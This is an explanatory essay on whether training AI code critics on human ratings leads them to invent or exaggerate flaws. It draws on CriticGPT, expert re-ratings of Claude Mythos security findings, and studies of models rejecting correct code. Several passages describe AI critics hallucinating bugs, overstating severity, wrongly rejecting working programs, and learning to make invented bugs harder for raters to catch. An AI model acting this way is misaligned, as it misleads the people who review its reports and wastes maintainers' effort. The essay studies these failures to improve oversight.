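The closest experiment changed the length of the criticism. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding new content. For example, they repeated the reviewer's summary or copied in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded review. The padded reviews scored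 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale, and 0.31 points higher on a 5-point scale for how well they supported their claims.

So even experts sometimes reward criticism for something other than its substance. Which superficial features they will reward is hard to predict, because the effect of length seems to depend on the reader. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI code reviewers and found that developers were less likely to act on long ones. The best predictor of action was a ready-made code change. A conference reviewer might take length as a sign of effort, while a developer with twenty comments to read might see it as extra work. Alarming language could also help in one setting and backfire in another. The study looked at the comments' length, clarity, relevance and type of explanation, among other things, but not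 at how serious they made a problem sound.

It also matters whose work the critic is judging. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending the rejection of their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after accounting for the reviews' length and quality. This is more than twice the effect of the padding. A critic that learns from developers' reactions to comments on their own code might therefore learn to play flaws down. Raters who judge critiques of a chatbot's code have much less reason to be defensive. (The authors in Saunders and colleagues' check were judging criticism of their own summaries, but they had written those to be misleading, so hurt pride probably didn't distort the 71% and 73% very much.)

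People's ratings of criticism partly reflect its quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious medical paper with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings correlated somewhat with the number of known flaws each reviewer reported. Training an AI critic on such ratings would therefore reward it for finding real flaws, even if it also rewarded exaggerating them.

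### How well the premises hold up

There is direct evidence that some bad criticism gets past raters. Saunders and colleagues' labelers had no time limit, yet the summary writers rejected nearly three in ten of the criticisms those labelers recorded. But the writers were judging whether a flaw was valid. Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice that a real flaw is overstated. In the toy model, that detection rate determines whether exaggerating severity increases the critic's reward.

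The claim that training makes successful exaggeration more frequent is supported only by analogy, at least when the raters are human. The analogy with Wen and colleagues' models is fairly close for hallucinated bugs, since made-up evidence would help a critic just as much. It is weaker for exaggerated severity. The evidence on confident language is also indirect, because it comes from people and reward models judging answers, not critiques. It makes overconfidence a plausible result of approval training, though the reward models' judgments support this more strongly than the people's do.

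None of these studies tested whether checking a flaw's severity takes more work than reading a claim about it. This is hard to doubt in cases like the error message, but it may well be false when a quick test would reveal the flaw's consequences.

The remaining premise is that raters give more credit for a flaw that sounds more serious. It is untested, and it is the premise most likely to be wrong. Reddit users and Community Alignment's raters disagree about whether emphasizing harm is good, and authors give lower ratings to harsh reviews of their own papers. If raters don't reward alarming descriptions, training critics on approval could still encourage hallucinated bugs and overconfidence, but exaggerated severity would need another explanation.

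## What OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment found

CriticGPT is the main published case of a critic trained on people's ratings of its critiques, so it should exaggerate flaws if training on approval has that effect. McAleese and colleagues recorded how often its critiques contained problems that raters considered trivial or fake. Training on ratings made the critic more cautious than ChatGPT, and raters found fewer false claims in its critiques, which counts against the simple version of the incentive argument. How much it counts depends on what the raters knew and which questions were on their form.

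### The rating form

A rater saw four critiques of the same program side by side and scored each from 1 to 7 on the form's six questions, which covered the known bug, missed severe problems, nitpicks, fake problems, conciseness and overall quality relative to the other critiques. Only the overall score trained the reward model. The researchers used the other five scores to compare critics, and what those scores measured affected training only if it influenced the rater's overall score. OpenAI had told raters to favour accuracy, so a fake problem should usually have lowered a critique's overall score, but the raters decided by how much.

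The form also recorded only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, so a critique with one counted the same as a critique with five.

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on ratings of critiques and on as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as their computing budget allowed. CriticGPT's reward therefore partly reflected what people like in a chatbot's answers, which may include a confident tone.

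### How CriticGPT compared with people and ChatGPT

The researchers tested the critics on two sets of faulty programs. In one, people had planted the bugs. In the other, ChatGPT had made the mistakes, and an earlier rater had noticed them and given the answer a low score. These natural bugs were less severe on average and easier to find, but they are more like the bugs a critic would encounter in practice.

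On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons (69% confidence interval 60.5% to 65.1%) and to ChatGPT's in 62.7% (59.6% to 65.8%), counting ties as half a win. The usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide but still well above 50%. On the planted bugs, CriticGPT beat the human critiques more than 80% of the time.

The human critics were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with a self-reported median of five years' Python experience. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse than CriticGPT mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. Part of CriticGPT's lead may therefore come from listing more problems.

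ChatGPT and CriticGPT both reported far more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than people did, but CriticGPT reported substantially fewer than ChatGPT. OpenAI says this is partly why raters preferred CriticGPT. That fits the hopeful view of approval training, in which raters notice false claims and mark them down.

People working with CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people alone. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to those of unaided people in 60.4% of comparisons on natural bugs. Each contractor started with a critique written by CriticGPT and could keep, delete or edit its comments and add new ones. Contractors often deleted comments, which probably explains the drop in false claims, but they kept many others unchanged and seldom edited the wording. This process can therefore remove an invented bug, but if CriticGPT exaggerated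 a real flaw, the exaggeration probably remained.

### Why critics that invent more bugs also catch more

McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. This is because a critic that is unsure which bugs are real will catch more of them if it reports more of what it suspects, but more of its reports will also be wrong.

Suppose a critic finds five possible flaws in a program and correctly estimates the chance that each is real: 90%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it reports only the two that are more likely real than not, it will make 1.5 true reports and 0.5 false ones on average. If it reports all five, it will average 2.1 true reports and 2.9 false ones. It catches 40% more real flaws, but makes almost six times as many false reports, and its precision falls from 75% to 42%.

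A critic can produce the longer list without exaggerating. If it says the last suspected flaw has a one-in-ten chance of being real, the reader can judge how seriously to take it. The critic is overconfident only if it describes that flaw in the same tone as one with a 90% chance. A high rate of false reports may therefore come from an honest critic that reports even unlikely flaws.

Newer models show the same trade-off. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI auditor read short Python functions that had all passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. In a single reading, it flagged an average of 10.7% of the faulty functions. Combining the flags from eight independent readings raised this to 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions and 36.0%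 of the correct ones.

A better critic can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. In an exploratory comparison with four readings each, Dong found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than the standard auditor, while flagging about as many correct ones. A critic that reports fewer false bugs than another may therefore be more accurate, or it may just be reporting fewer bugs overall.

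### Choosing among 28 critiques

After training on the ratings, CriticGPT wrote rather short critiques. To get longer ones without retraining it, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The procedure relies on the critiques' format, in which CriticGPT quotes a passage (a "highlight") from the answer and comments on it.

1. The procedure types the symbols that open a highlight, so the critic has to pick some passage and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
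2. The reward model scores all four, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure removes the marker that ends each critique, along with any closing paragraph that contains no highlight. It then opens another highlight, and the critic continues each of the two critiques in four ways, which makes eight new candidates.
4. The scoring and extending continue until there have been four rounds. The first produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each, or 28 in all.
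5. From all 28, including the short ones from the first round, the procedure picks the critique with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + b × number of highlights

Here b is a bonus for each highlight, so the procedure can choose a critique with one more highlight even if its reward model score is up to b lower. The table shows three candidates with invented scores.

| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total when b = 0.1 | Total when b = 0.3 | Total when b = 0.5 |
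|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Long | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The short critique scores highest with the smallest bonus, the medium one with the middle bonus and the long one with the largest. The critic and its 28 candidates stay the same, so users can adjust the trade-off by changing only the bonus. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. The researchers used the four-highlight setting for most of their published results.

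The bonus matters for the incentive argument because it can outweigh the raters' predicted preference. In the example, the long critique scores one point less than the short one, so the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the short one about 73% of the time. A large enough bonus selects the long one anyway. Its false claims then result from an engineer's choice to look harder for bugs, since approval alone would have favored the short critique. Some of the published CriticGPT's false claims may have arisen this way, though the paper reports the lengths that its settings produced and not the bonuses.

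Forcing the critic to highlight passages has a similar effect. Every candidate critique has to quote at least one passage and comment on it, which makes it very hard for the critic to report that a program is fine.

But the search also selects for approval, because each round keeps the critiques that the reward model scores highest. If the model scores alarming language even slightly higher, choosing the best of many candidates will favour that language without any further training. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they don't measure how alarming the critiques were.

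The researchers also didn't know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive. CriticGPT influenced OpenAI's later code reviewer but wasn't itself suitable for deployment, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

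### Evidence against a simple incentive to exaggerate

The version of CriticGPT without search is the better test of approval training because its critiques aren't affected by the search bonus. On natural bugs, this version was more conservative than ChatGPT. Its claims were much more precise, but it could miss more bugs. If raters had simply rewarded alarming criticism, it should have made more claims than ChatGPT and got more of them wrong.

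A more cautious critic isn't necessarily better at recognising mistakes, because it can raise its precision by keeping quiet about anything doubtful. In *Critique-RL*, rewarding the critic based on the revised answer made it better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind.

CriticGPT seems to have become a better critic, not just one that reports fewer problems. The ChatGPT model it was compared with had received far more training, so McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of ChatGPT with a smaller dataset and a setup closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search had higher precision and higher recall on natural bugs than this version. If it had only learned to report fewer problems, its precision would have risen and its recall would have fallen. Search doesn't explain the gain either. When the researchers applied the same search and reward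 model to ChatGPT, its critiques covered more problems but never became very precise.

The reward model also seems to have given higher scores to true criticism, at least to some extent. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. When the researchers focused on answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, they found more problems and fewer hallucinations. If the reward model had mainly given high scores to alarming but invented problems, they should have found more hallucinations among those answers.

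The same experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a critique helps reviewers or merely persuades them. In 24% of the cases they reviewed, people said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave such a low rating to an answer the first rater had called "flawless" only 6% of the time. Some of the difference is expected, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem. The rest could come from real flaws that the first rater missed or from people believing an overstated critique. Missed flaws probably explain a good part of it, because people miss a lot when they work alone, but these reviewers had no description of a known flaw to check the critique against.

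### What the comparison leaves open

ChatGPT was itself trained on human ratings, so the experiment compared a model trained on ratings of critiques with one trained on ratings of ordinary answers. If the second kind of training had already made ChatGPT exaggerate, CriticGPT could exaggerate less than ChatGPT but still more than a model with no such training. This is a realistic worry because, after the training that Wen and colleagues studied, people accepted more wrong arguments about a text and accepted more of them with complete confidence. A cleaner comparison would test the model that CriticGPT and ChatGPT both started from as a critic, if it could follow the instructions well enough.

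The raters' knowledge is a second complication. In both test sets they had a description of a real bug, and in training they usually did. The paper says that the large majority of the training data came from programs with planted bugs. However, dividing the totals by the averages in its own table of text lengths gives roughly 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 without. If that table covers the data that trained the final critic, raters had no known bug to refer to for more than 40% of the programs, and the critic still became more precise. That would make the result somewhat stronger evidence against the incentive argument than the paper's own description suggests. (Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse, but the researchers suspect noisy ratings and don't report whether those critics exaggerated.)

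Training on planted bugs may also have made CriticGPT more cautious for reasons mostly unrelated to raters catching exaggeration. In each of those comparisons, one of the four critiques was the rater's own description of the bug. These descriptions averaged about 126 tokens, while the models' critiques averaged 310, and raters usually scored their own work more generously than independent raters did. The reward model was therefore probably trained on many cases where a short critique about a single bug beat a longer list, and a critic trained on those cases would learn to be brief. McAleese and colleagues also observed that CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of errors that were rare among the planted bugs. Ratings of ordinary critiques, without a rater's own description among them, might not encourage the same restraint.

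The study's biggest weakness is how it measured false claims. The study counted a hallucinated bug only if a rater recognised it as false, and the raters who evaluated the critic came from the same pool as those who had trained it. Suppose that before training, a critic invents ten bugs and raters recognise eight of them as false. Training teaches it to avoid inventions that raters recognise, and it now invents eight bugs that are harder to check. Raters recognise only three of these. The measured number of hallucinations falls from eight to three, but the number that fool raters rises from two to five.

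No evidence shows that this happened to CriticGPT, and the drop in recognised hallucinations is probably at least partly real. But knowing about one bug gives raters little protection against it, since that only helps them check claims about that bug. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or fake problems.

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which tests rather than raters determined the right answer. People saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions, written by an early version of the critic without search, didn't significantly change their accuracy. The critic evidently didn't mislead them badly. But an exaggerating critic would have made both solutions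 look worse, and the effects could largely have cancelled out when people chose between them. Asking people to accept or reject one solution at a time would detect exaggeration better.

The experiment suggests that training on raters' rankings can reduce the false claims they notice, when the raters often know of a real bug and have instructions to prefer accurate criticism. This is good evidence that an approval reward doesn't have to make a critic worse. It is weaker evidence about raters who have no known bug and no instructions about accuracy, such as developers clicking a thumbs-up on a comment.

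The experiment shows almost nothing about severity, because the form had no question about it. CriticGPT could have become more accurate about which flaws exist but more alarmist in describing them, and its scores for nitpicks and fake problems would still have improved. Its warnings about the file-access function show that the finished critic sometimes overstated real flaws, but not whether training made it do so more often. The researchers had some of the data needed to find out. People had used a seven-point scale to rate the severity of the bugs that human critiques caught in both test sets, but the researchers used these ratings only to compare the two sets. Comparing the ratings with how CriticGPT described the same bugs at the start and end of its training would have directly tested for severity inflation.

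## How often current AI reviewers report false or overstated flaws

The CriticGPT experiment did not measure whether the model exaggerated the severity of flaws, but software security teams routinely rate severity to decide how soon to fix each flaw. In 2026 AI models began reporting security flaws by the thousand, and human experts have re-rated many of them, so we can now measure how often experts agree with a model's severity rating. Other studies have measured how often models find fault with correct code.

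### When experts re-rate a model's findings

Most of the severity figures concern Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has used to search open-source software for security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws high or critical, and that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had carefully checked 1,752 of them. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. They lowered the other 493 real flaws, about 31% of the real ones, to medium or low, which makes about three overstated flaws for every false alarm.

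A month earlier, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported more favorable results. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. They came within one level of it in 98%. Exact agreement is a stricter test than the May figures use, because it counts a change from critical to high as a disagreement. By that test, the model's ratings would have been correct for at most 69% of the real flaws in the May sample.

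Differences in how samples are chosen can produce this sort of gap even if the model's accuracy never changes. Suppose a model rates the severity of 1,000 real flaws, of which 200 are high and 800 are medium, and gets 90% of each group right. It rates 180 of the high flaws and 80 of the medium flaws as high. Experts who re-rate all 1,000 flaws agree with the model 90% of the time, but experts who see only the 260 flaws it rated high lower 80 of them, or 31%.

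This imaginary model is not biased towards exaggeration, because it is just as likely to underrate a high-severity flaw as to overrate a medium one. But experts who review only the high ratings never see the 20 underrated flaws, so they can only revise ratings downwards. The numbers are invented but plausible. The imaginary model rates 26% of flaws high, and Mythos rated 27% of its 23,019 findings high or critical.

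Selection probably explains only part of the gap between April and May, because the April sample also favored severe bugs. Anthropic sent contractors the most severe bugs, after another Mythos agent had filtered out reports that were true but minor. Perhaps most of the 198 bugs in the April sample were clear-cut cases, while the May sample, almost nine times as large, included a larger share of doubtful ones.

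### What the latest ratings show

Anthropic's latest dashboard (2026), dated 2 November, covers Mythos and other Claude models. Each flaw can have up to three ratings, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines. Claude rates the flaw before any outside review. A security firm rates the flaw if it reviews it, and the project's maintainer may add a rating later, usually in a published security advisory. This table compares Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings.

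| Claude's rating | Firm said critical | Firm said high | Firm said medium | Firm said low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

The firms agreed exactly with 88% of Claude's ratings. Of the 1,430 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, the firms rated only 57 (4%) below high, compared with May's 31%.

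The sample has changed again, so we can't conclude that Claude has become much better at judging severity. The table includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, more than three times as many as the table contains. If a flaw becomes less likely to be reported once a firm has lowered its rating, many of the downgrades will be missing from the table. For example, if Anthropic had reported all 1,094 flaws that kept their rating in May but only 46 of the 493 that were downgraded, the downgrade rate among reported flaws would have been 4% then too.

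The boundary between critical and high should be less affected, since Anthropic prioritizes both. The firms lowered 132 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (44%), which is a lot of severity inflation for a maintainer who opens a report marked "critical".

Yet Claude's error rates at this boundary were similar in both directions. It underrated 19 of the 189 flaws that the firms called critical (10%), and it rated as critical 110 of the 1,222 that they called high (9%). Because there were more than six high flaws for every critical one, these similar rates produced far more overstatements than understatements. A well-calibrated rater would use "critical" more sparingly for this reason, but a model could produce this pattern without having learned to sound alarming.

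Most of the largest errors overstated the flaw. Claude rated 14 flaws critical that the firms rated low, and only 3 flaws low that the firms rated critical. A three-level gap is too large for a borderline call, so Claude probably misunderstood how people use the software or what an attacker could reach.

Maintainers disagree with Claude more than the firms do. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the flaws for which both were public. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so maintainers must have lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings. They know their own software best, but they may also want to play down its flaws, much as researchers in Goldberg and colleagues' study gave low marks to harsh reviews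 of their own papers. The comparison also covers a small and unusual group of flaws, because most maintainers' ratings come from published advisories.

None of these comparisons includes human researchers' reports, so they can't show whether Claude exaggerates more than people do. The closest comparison with humans concerns false alarms. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false alarm rate better than human testers'.

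### Complaints without a rate

Other companies have described the same problem without showing how common it is. OpenAI says that during the trial of Codex Security, its tool for finding security flaws, it cut the rate of findings with overstated severity by more than 90% and the false alarm rate by more than 50%. It gave no starting rate for either, and a 90% cut could be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%.

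XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had ten of its experts try Mythos before release. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that the model "tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings", but gives no figure. Mythos was better than many earlier models at rejecting false alarms, but it sometimes required so much evidence that it rejected real flaws. XBOW's business is checking whether suspected flaws work on live websites, so it has a reason to stress the difference between a theoretical flaw and one that matters in practice. Still, its complaint fits what the security firms found.

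Individual cases can look much worse than the averages. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes five Mythos findings that the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, received. After several hours' work, his team concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. Five findings are too few to compare with Anthropic's 90.6%. Curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and when few real flaws are left to find, mistakes make up a larger share of what a reviewer reports.

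In an even more extreme case, the company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of the 55 vulnerabilities listed in a single repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fakes still reached the US government's official database, and one of them received the maximum severity score of 10. This case doesn't show how often invented flaws get past official checks with high scores.

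Reports like these may be giving way to subtler ones. Early AI-written reports to curl described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. Stenberg wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that such fabrications had become uncommon by October. The newer reports were polished and technically correct, but "often wrong about security". Maintainers now spend hours or days on each one determining whether a real bug is also a vulnerability.

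### Rejecting code that works

A program that meets its requirements gives a clearer test for invented flaws, because there should be nothing to report. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models short Python programs and asked whether each one did what its written description required. In one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In another, they also asked for an explanation, and in the most demanding, they added a request for a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

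On one set of programming exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it only had to give a verdict and 73.2% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 false rejections by reason. In almost half, the model reported a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the false rejections apparently came from hallucinated bugs rather than nitpicks.

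But at least some of the bugs were real. Sabry Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and added Java programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports that the false rejection rate depended heavily on who had checked the answer key.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
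| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The original labels were unreliable partly because of a bug in the testing code. For the largest set of exercises, the code defined the tests but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as passing. Eight faulty programs in that set were labeled "correct", and they appeared 46 times because the set reused programs.

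For the audit, Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests available and removed those whose labels didn't match the results. He then took the programs labeled correct that the models had rejected and looked for inputs that made them fail. In all, 79 programs that had passed the audit turned out to be defective. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but the factorial of 6 is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. The largest round of checks exposed 39 new defects, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had correctly identified the defect.

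The corrected rates are probably slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that models had rejected, so some of the accepted programs may also be faulty and wrongly count as correct acceptances. The rates also depend on how one classifies 29 programs that fail only at numerical extremes, such as when a number grows too large for the computer to store. If these count as correct, the rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7%. A reviewer who rejects such a program has found a real bug, but perhaps one that no user will ever encounter. A yes-or-no test doesn't show whether the reviewer described the bug as minor or serious.

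Even a false rejection rate of 5.9% makes many rejections wrong when most code is correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, Farrag estimates that AI reviewers that explain and fix would correctly reject 9.9 of them and wrongly reject 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of all rejections would be mistakes. If 30 of the 100 are faulty, the share drops to 12%.

The rate also varies widely between models. On the audited labels, which still contained some defective programs, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs when it had to explain and fix, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. A stronger model doesn't always reject fewer correct programs, though. A coding agent that ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute programs rejected 18.2% of the correct ones in the set it reviewed. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only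 its own rewritten version, so it tested its repair without testing whether the original was broken.

### Chip designs and confident mistakes

Bad labels are less of a worry in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of chip designs. Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation and removed six pairs in which the simulator itself caused the "bug", leaving 114 pairs of correct and faulty designs.

The twelve models together wrongly rejected 325 correct designs and missed 59 faulty ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, which did fairly badly in Farrag's study, had the lowest false rejection rate here at 1.8%, while GPT-4.1 had the highest at 58.8%. A reviewer's tendency to invent flaws evidently depends on the task as well as the model. The models misapplied rules of the design language, objected to legal but less traditional ways of writing it, or invented timing requirements. These resemble the added requirements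 that Jin and Chen found.

Mahmud also had each model rate its confidence in its verdicts, so the study is one of the few direct measurements of overconfidence in reviewers. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts and got 79% of them right. Other models that answered briefly were similarly overconfident, but those that reasoned at length were well calibrated.

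Mahmud drew five answers per design from each of three models. Each model's five answers all agreed on at least 93% of the designs, and taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy. A model that wrongly rejects a design will usually reject it again.

### Explanations that don't need an approval reward

None of these data show the effect of an approval reward, because the tests used already trained models and nobody compared them with copies trained on a different reward. Approval may have contributed to the false and overstated reports, but several other causes could produce the same results, and there is direct evidence for some of them.

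The instructions are an obvious possible cause of false reports. Carlini and colleagues say their request to Mythos essentially amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Mythos may answer that there isn't one, but the wording implies that there is. Cloudflare found that models asked for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". Many of these reports use words like "possibly" or "could in theory", so they aren't overconfident in the usual sense. But if a model hedges nearly everything, the hedges do little to help a reader tell real bugs from false ones.

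In experiments, changing the prompt changed the false rejection rate without any retraining. The effect was often very large for the older models Jin and Chen tested. For the newer models Farrag tested, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the rate by only 2.2 percentage points on the corrected labels.

The order of the answer may matter more than its length. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason. Just reversing that order raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 points on average, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Telling them to trace the circuit step by step after giving the verdict did not help. Once a model has written "buggy", it seems to use the explanation to justify that answer. Jin and Chen's prompts also asked for the verdict first, which may be partly why their models did so badly.

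Missing context better explains the severity ratings. Anthropic says that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a flaw, and that the security firms usually give lower ratings because they take those rules into account. Stenberg likewise considers AI great at finding bugs but weak at understanding security context. OpenAI's tool now begins by working out what a project does, what it trusts and where attackers could reach it. Users can correct that description, and the tool can learn from their changes to its severity ratings. The added context may account for much of the 90% improvement, although OpenAI changed other things during the trial.

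Ignorance alone should lead to both overstatement and understatement. It leads mainly to overstatement if the model assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, for example that strangers can reach a function that only the program's owner calls. Many security professionals do something similar on purpose. The base score in CVSS, the usual scoring system for vulnerabilities, assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where the software might run. A maintainer who knows how people use the software may then give a lower rating without thinking that the original was dishonest.

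Different rating conventions could explain some of the gap between Claude and the maintainers, but outsiders can't tell how much. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the individual judgments behind them, so it isn't clear that all three parties used the same standard. Assessors can disagree even when they share a standard. For example, NVD shows two official assessments of CVE-2026-32721 that differ on whether an attacker needed local access to the machine or only a nearby network connection.

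Where incentives seem to have contributed to false reports, they may have been the incentives of the people submitting them. Curl used to pay for reports of security flaws, which gave anyone with a chatbot a reason to submit whatever it produced. Stenberg ended the payments in February 2026 because he was worn out by fabricated reports. Reports kept coming, and most of them now described real bugs, but the models had also improved by then, which may explain some of the change.

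## Scoring critics on bugs inserted on purpose

Experts can spend hours checking whether a reported flaw is real and still disagree about how serious it is. Inserting a flaw on purpose avoids much of this work because the rater already knows where it is. McAleese and colleagues made most of CriticGPT's training data this way.

### How OpenAI inserted the bugs

1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to add a subtle bug.
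2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. An existing AI critic reviews the altered program three times, and the contractor checks that it misses the bug at least once.
4. With the description in view, the same contractor then ranks it against three AI critiques of the program.

The check in step 3 is fairly lenient, because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three tries. A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of passing (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the check, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler, perhaps because contractors could see what the critic caught and try something harder. OpenAI also updated the critic twice, so contractors had to fool an early version of CriticGPT as well as ChatGPT.

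Inserting a bug might leave signs of editing, such as one clumsy line in otherwise tidy code, and a critic could learn to look for those signs instead of bugs. To check for this, the researchers trained separate models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the task takes some real understanding of the code.

### From "is this convincing?" to "did it name this bug?"

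A rater without a known bug to look for must judge every claim from scratch, and may well favour the critique that sounds most expert. A rater with a description of the inserted bug can check whether the critique names that bug, and pass or fail it on that basis, however well or badly it is written. The description also helps raters notice when a critique leaves out something important.

The answer to that question didn't directly set CriticGPT's reward, because the reward model learned from the raters' overall scores. The known bug could help only by making those scores more reliable, and there is some evidence that it did. Two raters comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when the program was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer, but they agreed significantly more often when it had an inserted bug with a description. The description may not be the reason,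 because the programs differed too, and raters may find it easier to agree about severe bugs. A better test would show two groups of raters the same programs and give only one group the descriptions.

Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. OpenAI measured this with GPT-4 in place of human raters and published no human evaluation. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward model worse, and the critic worse as a result. That seems plausible, but leaving out the inserted bugs probably also removed more than half of the training programs and most of the severe bugs, so disagreement may explain only part of the gap.

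### Why catches alone pay for long lists

If we know the bug, we can easily score a critique automatically by giving it 1 point if it names the bug and 0 if it doesn't. But a critic can raise its expected score just by making more claims. If each claim has an independent 20% chance of naming the bug, a critique with n claims names it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Claims in the critique | Chance of naming the bug | Average number of claims that don't name it |
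|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 4 |
| 10 | 89% | 8 |

Every extra claim raises the expected score. The tenth adds less than three percentage points, but the critic isn't penalised for it, so training would favour including it. In practice claims aren't independent, and a critic can put its best guesses first, so the gains would shrink faster than in the table but never become losses.

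CriticGPT's raters limited this problem by ranking whole critiques, with instructions to prefer concise and accurate ones. A company that replaced the raters with an automatic check for the known bug would save a lot of money but lose that protection. It could cap critiques at three claims to make the critic choose its best three, but the critic would still make three claims about a program with no flaws.

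### Programs with nothing to find

If every program in training has a bug, a critic that always reports one is always right. Training also needs bug-free programs as controls, so that a critic with this habit loses reward. On these programs, the critic should earn its reward by reporting that it found no problems.

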